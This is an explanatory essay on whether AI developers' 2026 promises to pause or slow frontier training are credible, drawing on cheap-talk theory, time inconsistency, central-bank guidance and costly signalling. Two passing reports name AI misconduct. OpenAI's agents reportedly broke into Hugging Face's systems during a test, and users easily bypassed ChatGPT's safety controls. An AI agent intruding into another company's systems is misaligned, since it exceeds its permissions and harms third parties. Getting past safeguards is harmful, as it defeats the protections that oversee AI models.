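# Can AI developers' promises to pause or slow down be believed?

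## What do AI developers mean when they promise to pause or slow down?

When an AI company promises to pause or slow down, it publicly commits to holding back some of the work that makes its systems more capable. The most important promises come from companies that build frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have said the most on the subject. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company compete with them.

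Outsiders asked for restraint first. In 2023 an open letter signed by Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among others, called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. According to The Indian Express, neither Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's, signed it. During 2026 both men began to talk about slowing down, and by the end of November both companies had reported delays. They used the same few words for very different promises, and sometimes without committing to anything.

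### What a company can pause

Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and research effort. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), attributed most long-run progress to computing power and described an AI system as roughly the product of one simple optimization step repeated an enormous number of times.

Most of that repetition usually happens in pretraining, the first stage of building a large model. The developer trains a very large predictor on vast amounts of data until it becomes good at guessing the next fragment of a text. According to Pachocki, whose account is summarized in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, later techniques bring out what the predictor can do. In one of these, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another AI) scores the attempts, and training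 strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI used this kind of training to produce its reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering.

The company can then use the model internally, sometimes well before any customer sees it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So a model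 may already be speeding up work on its successor before its public release, which is the last step and the one that outsiders notice.

A developer can halt any one of these activities while continuing the others. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that Anthropic kept selling its existing models during its six-week delay to pretraining in late 2026. A developer that halts pretraining can also continue reinforcement learning on an existing model, which can make that model more capable.

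At the same time, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period that restricts only internal use. During this period, the company will not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Anthropic can continue training models during both the waiting period and these deployment delays.

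A pause can also stop research while products stay in use. One proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. Governments could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run the models they already have.

It is debatable which kind of pause sets a company back most. If, as Pachocki believes, progress in pretraining is the best guide to how AI is advancing, then delaying a training run is a bigger sacrifice than delaying a product. Judging any pause requires knowing which activity stops, for which models, for how long, and who decides when it starts again. Anthropic named the activity and a minimum length, and kept the decision to restart for itself.

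### Pacing, pausing and leaving

Much of the discussion in 2026 was about "pacing" rather than pausing. By late July, some OpenAI researchers had signed a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". The best-known definition of the word came in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming the work. He added that progress would still seem fast.

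Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the first step. To control the pace, Amodei suggested checkpoints that a model could pass only if the evidence of its alignment was strong enough for its abilities. He also raised the possibility of limiting computing power, the nature of training runs, or the internal use of AI to improve AI.

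A promise to slow down is harder to verify than a promise to pause. During a pause, the named activity stops, and an inspector with access could check whether it has. To tell whether a company has slowed down, an inspector would also need to know how fast it would otherwise have gone, and only the company has a decent estimate of that.

Pausing and slowing down can overlap, because a company may slow down by taking short pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable on 30 November, but also reported a delay to pretraining. The two statements are consistent because he was rejecting a halt to development as a whole. It is less clear whose halt he had in mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took him to mean an American pause, or an Anthropic one, that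 China did not join. Mowshowitz wanted him to say outright whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part.

Others use "pacing" to mean something stronger than Amodei does. The AI Futures Project considers a mandatory pause on capability gains the simplest form of pacing. Altman therefore did not commit to a particular method or speed when he wrote, in reply to Amodei's September essay, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier".

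Leaving the field goes further than pausing or slowing down, since a company that leaves stops everything for good. Amodei described having faced the question of "whether to work in the field at all" and chose to stay. He argued that a careful company near the front can draw others toward safer practice and so make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist. A developer that reasons this way has a motive not to slow down so much that it loses its place. Amodei was fairly open about this in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

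### Six kinds of statement

AI developers make six kinds of statements about slowing down, and the useful test for each is what the developer would have to do to break it. Statements of intent, conditional commitments and matching pledges can be broken, although very little would count as breaking some of them. The other three kinds are forecasts, calls on others to act and reports of a delay, none of which commit the developer to anything it could break.

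Altman made a forecast in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If OpenAI never slows down, Altman won't have broken a promise, and because he said "may", he won't have been wrong either. Pachocki went a little further on 6 September when he wrote that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. His forecast could prove wrong, but he wouldn't have broken a promise either.

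In the same essay, Pachocki said OpenAI intends to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI would break this by continuing to scale when restraint was needed. But Pachocki gave no threshold, and OpenAI decides when restraint is needed, so an outsider would have to show that the company had concluded it should hold back and then did not. Anthropic's waiting period is also an intention, but it is much easier to break, because using a new frontier model to work on its successor's capabilities on day ten would do so. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what AI labs have committed to, advised them to explain their plans for various situations but to keep those plans distinct from binding commitments. A company may have good reasons to change a plan. Its audience has a grievance mainly if it took the plan for a promise, which is more likely when the wording is loose.

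A conditional commitment is a promise to act if a stated condition is met. Amodei made one on 30 November 2026. After stating his belief that AI can be built safely, he added in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The pause promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on catastrophic risk first issued in September 2023, was also conditional. Anthropic would break Amodei's promise if it stopped believing that AI can be built safely but kept building it. The problem is that this condition is a belief inside the company. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained why he thought he would notice if safe development became impossible, or why he would then stop. AI Lab Watch had recommended tying such promises to warning signs. If a company named a specific test result in advance, outsiders could hold it to its promise.

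A matching pledge is a commitment to do something if other developers do the same. For example, on 12 September 2026 Altman posted "we will do the same", promising to match Anthropic's acceptance of embedded evaluators. He did not promise to match a slowdown. Anthropic had already met the condition, so OpenAI would break the pledge if it refused evaluators the access he described. By December, Mowshowitz was complaining that the laboratories were not granting that access in full.

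Developers' wording on slowing itself has been weaker. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing alongside other leading laboratories, which does not commit it to doing so, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had said in June that laboratories, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* read this as a promise that applied only if every rival joined, and dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept". A company can break such a pledge only by carrying on after the others have stopped. AI Lab Watch recommended that the company explain what assurance about its rivals it would accept.

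A call is a request that others act, or that everyone act together. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki wrote, "I further propose common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. He wanted developers to commit to stopping at an agreed level until their ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. He did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). His proposal would become a commitment only once developers accepted it.

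In June, OpenAI had called more broadly for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary (covered by Gizmodo). By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. A company that calls for a law and then lobbies against it can fairly be accused of hypocrisy, but that is different from breaking a promise.

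OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a delay: "in September, we paused training and evaluation of our most capable models". That statement is true if OpenAI did pause, whatever it does next, and a lie if it did not. Reports often come with a promise, however. Anthropic also said that it would extend its pretraining delay if safety and security progress did not satisfy it by January, which is a conditional commitment that it could break.

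### Who is listening

When a developer promises to pause, a rival wants to know whether it can slow down too without falling behind, or whether it has a chance to get ahead. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so the length of a pause and the activity it covers matter a great deal to a competitor. OpenAI complained in November of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". To fill that gap, a rival needs evidence of what the developer has stopped doing, which an expression of concern does not provide.

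Investors want to know what a delay would cost. In October 2026, the month before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic filed a prospectus that disclosed a delay of more than a month to pretraining. Tech Trenches pointed out that the prospectus listed the delay among its risk factors, with a warning that safety measures could slow the company's gains relative to competitors, whereas the later essay presented the delay as leadership on safety. Tech Trenches meant this as criticism, but believed that something had really been delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

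Governments want to know whether voluntary restraint is enough or they must legislate, whether the companies would accept a law that bound them too, and whether slowing down at home would let China take the lead. Amodei wrote his November essay largely for lawmakers and outlined possible legislation in it. He had already said in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, so officials are hearing, in part, a request for permission.

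Employees want to know whether their managers will act on the dangers employees have warned about. "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down," wrote Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the petition. Recruits listen too, and Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. Staff can also spot an empty announcement more easily than outsiders can. For example, Anthropic said that it was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, and those employees know whether they moved.

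The public wants to know how dangerous the technology is and whether the people warning about it mean what they say. Most people will see little more than a headline, and one announcing a training delay "over safety concerns" could easily make them think something had gone wrong at Anthropic, even though Amodei had said that no incident prompted the decision.

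## Can a promise about future AI development change what people do now?

A promise to pause can change behavior long before the pause begins, because people who invest, hire and legislate act on what they expect. A rival deciding this year whether to build a data center has to guess how strong its competitors will be when it opens. If the rival believes the leading developer will stop training for six months, it may build more slowly, or faster in the hope of catching up. An engineer choosing between two job offers makes a similar guess, and so does a legislator deciding whether to keep pursuing a bill.

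Share prices can move within minutes of a promise to slow AI development, because most of what a shareholder pays for is future profit. A promise that nobody believes won't change how much profit investors expect. In July 2026 Axios linked roughly 40% of the stock market to AI, and reported that a record third of American wealth depended on those same shares. So if a company announced a slowdown and investors believed it, people could become poorer that day, before any engineer had stopped work.

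### When costless words inform

Altman's remark in July that "we may have to pace" AI development is what economists call cheap talk, since he gave up nothing by saying it and it bound nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that ignoring all statements of this kind is a mistake. Such talk doesn't directly hurt the speaker, but people respond to it, and a listener who acts on a lie may do something that hurts the liar too.

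In Farrell and Rabin's example, a company called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and Sally, the applicant, knows her own ability. Suppose she would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability were high, and overwhelmed in the demanding one if it were low. She then has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from her claim to have high ability, because she would make it either way.

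If an accident at either company would hurt both, a developer that warns a rival about a specific security flaw in both companies' models is roughly in Sally's first position. A developer that tells its rivals the whole field should slow down is closer to her second, because it gains if they do, whether or not the danger is real.

Many cases lie in between, where the speaker and the listener want similar things but the speaker would like to exaggerate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker can still inform the listener, but only vaguely, by revealing the range in which the truth lies. To see why precise claims fail, suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 10, and lawmakers consider every value equally likely. The developer wants them to act as if the danger were one point higher than it is. If they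 believed its numbers, it would add a point each time. Once they learned to subtract one, it would add two, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

Suppose instead that the developer can only call the danger "low" (below 3) or "high" (above 3), and that lawmakers act on the middle of each band, 1.5 or 6.5. A developer whose model rates 2 would like them to act on 3. Since 1.5 is much nearer to 3 than 6.5 is, the developer honestly calls the danger low. Even this becomes harder as the developer's urge to exaggerate grows, and if it wanted to exaggerate by 2.5 points or more, no message would inform lawmakers. So a vague warning may be as precise as the audience could sensibly believe, rather than evasive.

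*Cheap Talk* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024), a set of lecture notes, covers the two extremes. If the speaker and listener have identical interests, the speaker can reveal everything, while in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, talk achieves nothing. AI developers fit neither case well because they compete for the same customers but would presumably all suffer from a catastrophe.

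Listeners can also ignore cheap talk without being logically inconsistent, and a speaker whom everyone ignores has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin considered this absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. They thought people start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

There is field evidence that messages anyone can easily send can work this way. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that sellers who listed items at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A round number is as easy to type as any other. Buyers can still learn from it because a seller in a hurry will accept lower offers to sell quickly, and a patient seller won't want to attract those offers. People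 can learn from a promise to slow down in the same way only if a developer that did not mean it would dislike their response.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

A developer can make a promise sincerely and still not want to keep it when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account of this problem, using the example of a government that wants no houses in a flood plain and would rather not pay for levees. The government can announce that it will never build levees there, but people know that once the houses exist, it will find it best to protect them. So people build the houses, and the government then builds the levees.

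This is time inconsistency: the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott showed where the two come apart in a model with two periods. The promiser acts in each period (π₁, then π₂), and other people respond in each (x₁, then x₂). S measures how good the whole outcome is, and the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how other people's decisions depend on policy. The best plan for π₂, chosen in advance, satisfies

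∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The first two terms cover the later action's direct effect and its effect on what others do afterward. The final term covers what people did earlier because they expected that action. By the second period, people have already made those earlier choices, so a promiser who decides again at that point drops the final term and usually chooses something other than what was promised.

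For an AI developer, π₂ could be a decision to stop training once its models reach a dangerous level, and x₁ could be everything that others do in the meantime because they expect it to stop. Rivals may slow their spending, researchers may join, and legislators may leave the matter to the company. By the time its models reach that level, the developer has already had these benefits and faces only the disadvantages of stopping.

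If a developer that has promised to pause is ahead when the time comes, stopping means giving up profits and perhaps the lead. Its managers can tell themselves that the world is safer with a careful company in front, which is close to Amodei's argument for entering the field. If the developer is behind, stopping does nothing to restrain the leader, and its managers can conclude that the sacrifice would be pointless. A developer in front can at least stop for a while without losing first place. But its rivals can't know in advance whether it will be ahead or behind, and it would have a respectable reason to continue in either case.

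A developer doesn't have to be greedy or shortsighted to be tempted to break its promise. Kydland and Prescott assumed a policymaker who has an agreed social goal and considers the whole future, and remarked that such a person is hard to fault. A developer that is frightened of its own model will want to stop regardless of what it promised, so it will keep a promise to pause, but the promise is also less necessary. Time inconsistency matters most when a pause would mainly protect other people and the burden would fall mainly on the developer.

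### What central banks' promises have achieved

Central banks face the same difficulty, and there is much better data on them. They use forward guidance, which means public statements about where they expect or intend to set future interest rates. A company borrowing for ten years pays a rate that depends on the interest rates lenders expect over those ten years, so a change in expectations affects its decisions now. By December 2008 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, had cut its main rate almost to zero and could hardly cut further, so it turned to forward guidance. It said it expected rates to stay exceptionally low "for some time", then "for an extended period", then at least through mid-2013, and finally through late 2014.

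In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) distinguished two ways to read the committee's "late 2014" statement. It may have been Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, in which the committee forecast a weak economy and the low rates it would choose in one anyway. Or it may have been Odyssean guidance, in which the committee promised to keep rates low even after a recovery had begun, so that people would spend more in 2012. The name comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Only Odyssean guidance commits the speaker, so only Odyssean guidance suffers from time inconsistency. Once the recovery came, the committee would worry about inflation and want to raise rates, and only concern for its reputation would hold it to its promise.

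AI developers' statements can also be either forecasts (Delphic) or commitments (Odyssean). Pachocki's expectation that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace was Delphic. A promise to stop is Odyssean if it covers a case where the developer would otherwise carry on. It may not be clear from the wording which kind a statement is, as it wasn't with the Federal Reserve's "late 2014" guidance.

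Campbell and colleagues, who all worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used futures prices, which reflect the interest rates that traders expect, to measure how far the committee's statements moved expectations. They compared prices before and after each statement and separated surprises about the current rate from surprises about its later path. From 1994 to 2007, path surprises accounted for 90% of the variation in the rate that traders expected a year ahead. A change in wording could shift expectations even when the committee took no action. The largest path surprise in earlier research came in January 2004, when the committee left its rate unchanged but replaced a phrase about keeping policy loose for "a considerable period" with one about being "patient".

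Borrowing costs moved with expected interest rates. When a path surprise raised the rate expected a year ahead by one percentage point, yields on ten-year government bonds rose by a little over half a point and those on long-term corporate bonds by about a third of a point. Campbell and colleagues estimated effects at least as large for the crisis period, from August 2007 to December 2011, but they had only about 40 announcements to study.

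So traders believed the committee, but they may have taken its statements as forecasts rather than promises. Standard theory implies that an unexpected hint of higher rates should make people expect more unemployment and less inflation. Before the crisis, professional forecasters tended to lower their unemployment forecasts instead. The best explanation, according to Campbell and colleagues, is that forecasters assumed the committee knew something good about the economy that they did not. A follow-up paper, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017), attributes these responses entirely to Delphic guidance. It leaves much of the movement in futures prices unexplained, which leaves open whether the committee ever got a binding promise across.

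Guidance can also backfire. On 18 March 2009 the committee announced huge bond purchases and said that rates would stay low for an extended period. The ten-year yield fell by about half a percentage point, as intended. But traders also concluded that the recovery would come sooner than expected, and the rate they expected two quarters ahead rose by 0.6 points. Similarly, if a developer announces a pause, its rivals may conclude that it has built something remarkable and speed up their own work.

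I would expect developers to have a harder time than the Federal Reserve.

The committee meets on a schedule and sets a rate that everyone can see, and forecasters can compare years of its statements with its decisions. From 1996 to 2007, it communicated about 80% of its departures from its usual behavior at least a quarter in advance. AI developers, by contrast, have announced few pauses, and outsiders can't watch a training run.

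### Products announced early

The closest evidence from business concerns companies that announce products long before they can sell them. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) described these announcements as strategic signals to customers, competitors, distributors and investors, which can do damage if the company doesn't deliver. A company may hope customers will wait for its product and rivals will give up on theirs. People in the software business call a product that arrives very late or never "vaporware".

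Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found that, of 123 important software products that companies announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, 47% came out more than three months late. A late product doesn't prove that the company was bluffing, since software projects overrun for many innocent reasons. A company that does bluff can therefore escape blame, and an AI developer that ended a pause early could do the same by citing new safety results.

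Theorists disagree about when bluffing is profitable. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, treated early announcements as cheap talk and found that concern for reputation can make them partly informative about a product's quality. Ofek and Ergin Turut (2013), in *Vaporware, suddenware, and trueware*, found that a company that could lie to deter rivals may instead prefer to stay silent or tell the truth. In their model, an established company that forecasts the market well keeps quiet if an announcement would do little for demand, presumably because rivals would learn that the market is worth entering. If the gain in demand is large, it announces truthfully, even with no penalty for lying. Bao (2008), in another paper titled *Vaporware*, found that bluffing is profitable only for a company with a small market share and a much better product to offer, because a dominant company's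 own customers stop buying while they wait. This contradicts the usual view that bluffing suits dominant companies.

Investors also respond to announcements, though not always wisely. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed their deadlines for new products and found that announcing the delay cut their market value by 5.25% on average. Investors might react less harshly to a deliberate pause, since those delays were failures. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes a study of investors' first reactions to 208 vehicles that carmakers announced between 2001 and 2014. The reactions matched the vehicles' later performance only 48% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. A change in share price after a developer announces a pause therefore shows what investors expect, but is poor evidence that the developer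 will keep its word.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a developer that promises to pause may exaggerate what it will refrain from doing, not what it will do, as a company does when it announces a product. Customers also notice when a product misses its release date, whereas a promise to pause "if necessary" sets no date for checking whether the developer kept it.

### When belief is enough

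Even a rival that believes a promise to slow down may not slow down itself. In an invented example, a developer has promised to slow down, and its only rival must choose whether to do the same. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the rival, counting both profit and safety.

| | The developer slows | The developer races |
|---|---|---|
| The rival slows | 10 | −20 |
| The rival races | 6 | 0 |

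The rival most wants both to slow, which is worth 10 to it. Slowing alone is worth −20, because it loses its position and the race continues anyway. Racing is worth 6 if the developer slows and 0 if it doesn't. If the rival believes the developer will keep its promise with probability p, slowing is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, and racing is worth 6p. Slowing is better only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. A rival that is 80% confident will race, even though it would prefer that both slowed. If slowing alone were worth −5 instead of −20, the rival would need only about 56% confidence.

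If the 6 is instead 12, perhaps because the rival thinks a few months alone in the lead would win it most of the market, racing is worth 12p. Slowing is then better only if 18p is greater than 20, which is impossible because p can't exceed 1. Even if p is 1, the rival gets 10 from slowing and 12 from racing, so it races.

If the developer has the same payoffs as its rival, the version with the 6 is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each side wants to slow if it is confident enough that the other will, so a believed promise can be enough to get both to slow. The version with the 12 is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0, when they could have had 10 by slowing.

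Axios called the AI race a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because a laboratory that slows alone risks defeat. "Pacing the Frontier", a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. But slowing alone is just as bad in an assurance game. The difference is that a laboratory certain that all the others had slowed would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but would slow in an assurance game. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", which fits either game, because both sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race in both.

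A statement of intent has to pass another test besides the one Sally faced. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. In the assurance game, the developer's promise to slow down is self-committing, because a developer that expects its rival to slow in response gets 10 by slowing too and only 6 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise is not self-committing, because the developer gets 12 by breaking it.

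The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that even a self-committing promise may be worthless. A developer in the assurance game that has already decided to race still wants its rival to slow, since it then gets 6 instead of 0, so it would make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it. Farrell and Rabin took this objection seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. They also noted experiments in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behaved as if it were an assurance game, cooperating when they expected others to. It is unclear how far this applies to companies with investors and much larger stakes.

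Players in a prisoner's dilemma may also be able to cooperate if they play it repeatedly. Farrell and Rabin imagined one of two competing producers telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both care enough about future profits, each can hold back for as long as the other does and return to full production if the other cheats. Antitrust law discourages such talk about prices, which suggests that lawmakers think it can do harm. For AI developers, the arrangement depends on the next round mattering. A developer that expects one burst of progress to settle the race has little to fear from retaliation afterward.

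Otherwise, someone has to change the payoffs, through a costly signal, a matching pledge that others can enforce, or a law. In the version where racing alone is worth 12, suppose a government fines the rival 3 for racing while the developer slows. Racing alone is then worth 9, less than the 10 from slowing together, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The rival would still need to be more than 95% sure that the developer would keep its promise before slowing down.

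## What makes a promise to slow down believable?

In the invented example above, a rival has to be more than 83% sure that a developer will keep its promise before it slows down too. The promise alone won't make the rival that sure if a developer planning to race would say the same thing. The rival needs to see what economists call a costly signal, which is an act that a sincere developer would find worthwhile but an insincere one would lose too much by copying.

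### How long a pause has to be

Suppose two developers each promise to stop training if their models become dangerous. Only one means it, and outsiders can't tell which. Either could pause for some weeks now to show that it is serious. Being believed is worth 5 to each of them, because it attracts recruits and customers. Each week of pausing sets either developer back by 1, but the sincere one values the safety work it gets done in that week at 0.5. Its net loss is therefore 0.5 a week, compared with 1 for the insincere developer.

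If a pause of w weeks convinces people, the sincere developer gains 5 − 0.5w, which is positive when w is below 10. The insincere developer gains 5 − w, which is positive only when w is below 5. Both would profit from a three-week pause, so it wouldn't show which one is sincere. Neither would pause for twelve weeks. Only a pause of between 5 and 10 weeks distinguishes them, because only the sincere developer would profit from it. At seven weeks, for example, the sincere developer gains 1.5, while the insincere one would lose 2.

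More generally, let b be the value of being believed and c the cost of a week's pause, with S for the sincere developer and I for the insincere one. A pause separates them if

b_I / c_I < w < b_S / c_S

If both developers lost the same amount from each week of pausing, no length of pause would show which one was sincere. The same is true if the insincere developer has much more to gain from being believed. If being believed were worth 12 to it, for example, it would pause for up to twelve weeks, two more than the sincere developer could justify. Outsiders can't observe any of these four numbers directly, so they have to guess whether a six-week pause is long enough.

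A pause can still be useful even if some insincere developers would copy it. Suppose the rival starts out 75% sure that a developer is sincere, and thinks sincere developers are twice as likely as insincere ones to pause for six weeks. If the developer then pauses for six weeks, the rival's odds that it is sincere should rise from 3:1 to 6:1, or about 86%. That probability is just high enough for the rival to slow down, if it expects sincere developers to keep their promises.

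### Four ways to pay

Most of the theory comes from the study of war. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make threats and promises believable. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilize troops, or tie their hands by ensuring that their own public will punish them for backing down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. That leaves two other combinations, which he called installment costs and reducible costs. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

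An AI developer could use each of them to support a promise to pause:

| | The developer pays whatever it does later | What the developer pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost: it cancels a launch that it had prepared | Reducible cost: it hands over a deposit that it recovers by pausing |
| It pays later | Installment cost: it signs a ten-year contract to fund outside testing | Tied hands: it makes a public promise and loses customers and staff if it breaks it |

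A developer that cancels a launch can't get the lost sales back, so the loss doesn't affect whether it will want to pause next year. The loss can only reveal what kind of developer this is. Tying its hands, however, changes what the developer will want to do. If breaking a promise would earn it 8 but lose it 10 in customers, staff and trust, it will keep the promise even if it cares nothing about safety. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credited Fearon with separating signaling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. A developer needs commitment if it is sincere today but may be tempted later, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

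A public promise binds a developer only if people would notice a breach and act on it. CSET gives the example of a public commitment to test AI models, which is too vague to be binding unless the developer names the tests. Legal penalties would bind the developer more tightly than embarrassment does.

Installment costs are a weaker signal than they seem if the developer can stop paying them. Quek's example is a nuclear base in an allied country, which costs money for as long as it stays open. If closing the base costs more than running it, the country that runs it has a reason to keep it open. Otherwise, that country is also promising to keep paying, and needs something else to make that promise believable. A developer that pledges a fifth of its computing power to safety research every year has the same problem, because it can drop the pledge in the second year.

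Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek gave the example of a government that builds bomb shelters before a crisis. The shelters are expensive, but they would reduce the harm a war does to that government, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. He compared this to packing your bags before threatening to move out. A developer could prepare for a pause by planning other work for its engineers and lining up customers for the computing power that training would have used. It would recover most of the money spent on these preparations only if it paused. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. This is weaker evidence that a company will pause, because such models would be useful to it even if it broke its promise.

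In December 2017, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults to test how people respond to the four kinds of cost. Participants read that a country had threatened to go to war over a piece of territory, and that its signal had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 10 made it much more believable. With reducible costs, even a cost of 2 made the threat more believable.

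By analogy, a slightly inconvenient delay may persuade nobody, while a small deposit might. But Quek told his participants exactly what the signal had cost, whereas people judging an AI developer have to estimate the cost. They may also ignore an informative signal. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs as a signal, but their opponents gave way equally often with or without the signal.

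Real actions often combine several kinds of cost. According to political scientist Slantchev, military moves both sink costs and tie hands. A developer does both if it cancels a launch and tells its customers why. It loses the sales, and it gives those customers grounds to complain if it launches next week anyway.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A penalty leaves the forbidden option open to anyone willing to accept it, so removing the option altogether may be safest. For example, a developer could sign away the use of its training chips for a year under a contract that it can't cancel. A rival would then no longer need to worry about the developer's motives, but would still have to check whether the developer had other chips.

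### Claude and GPT-4

CSET's report also compared two real signals from AI companies. One was Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release an early version of its chatbot, Claude, which it had before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei recalled in February 2026 that the company had worried about starting an arms race, and he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT.

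OpenAI sent a different signal in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The card was supposed to show OpenAI's commitment to safety.

CSET thought Anthropic's signal worked better than OpenAI's. Anthropic held Claude back until another company had a similarly capable product on the market, which meant giving up possible revenue and showed that it was willing to avoid a frantic race. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. It found that GPT-4's system card had impressed researchers who wanted to understand the model, but had done less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key "research preview" and built it on a model that customers were already using. Its success alarmed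 competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. People also criticized OpenAI over copyright, its data labelers' working conditions, and how easily users could bypass its safety controls.

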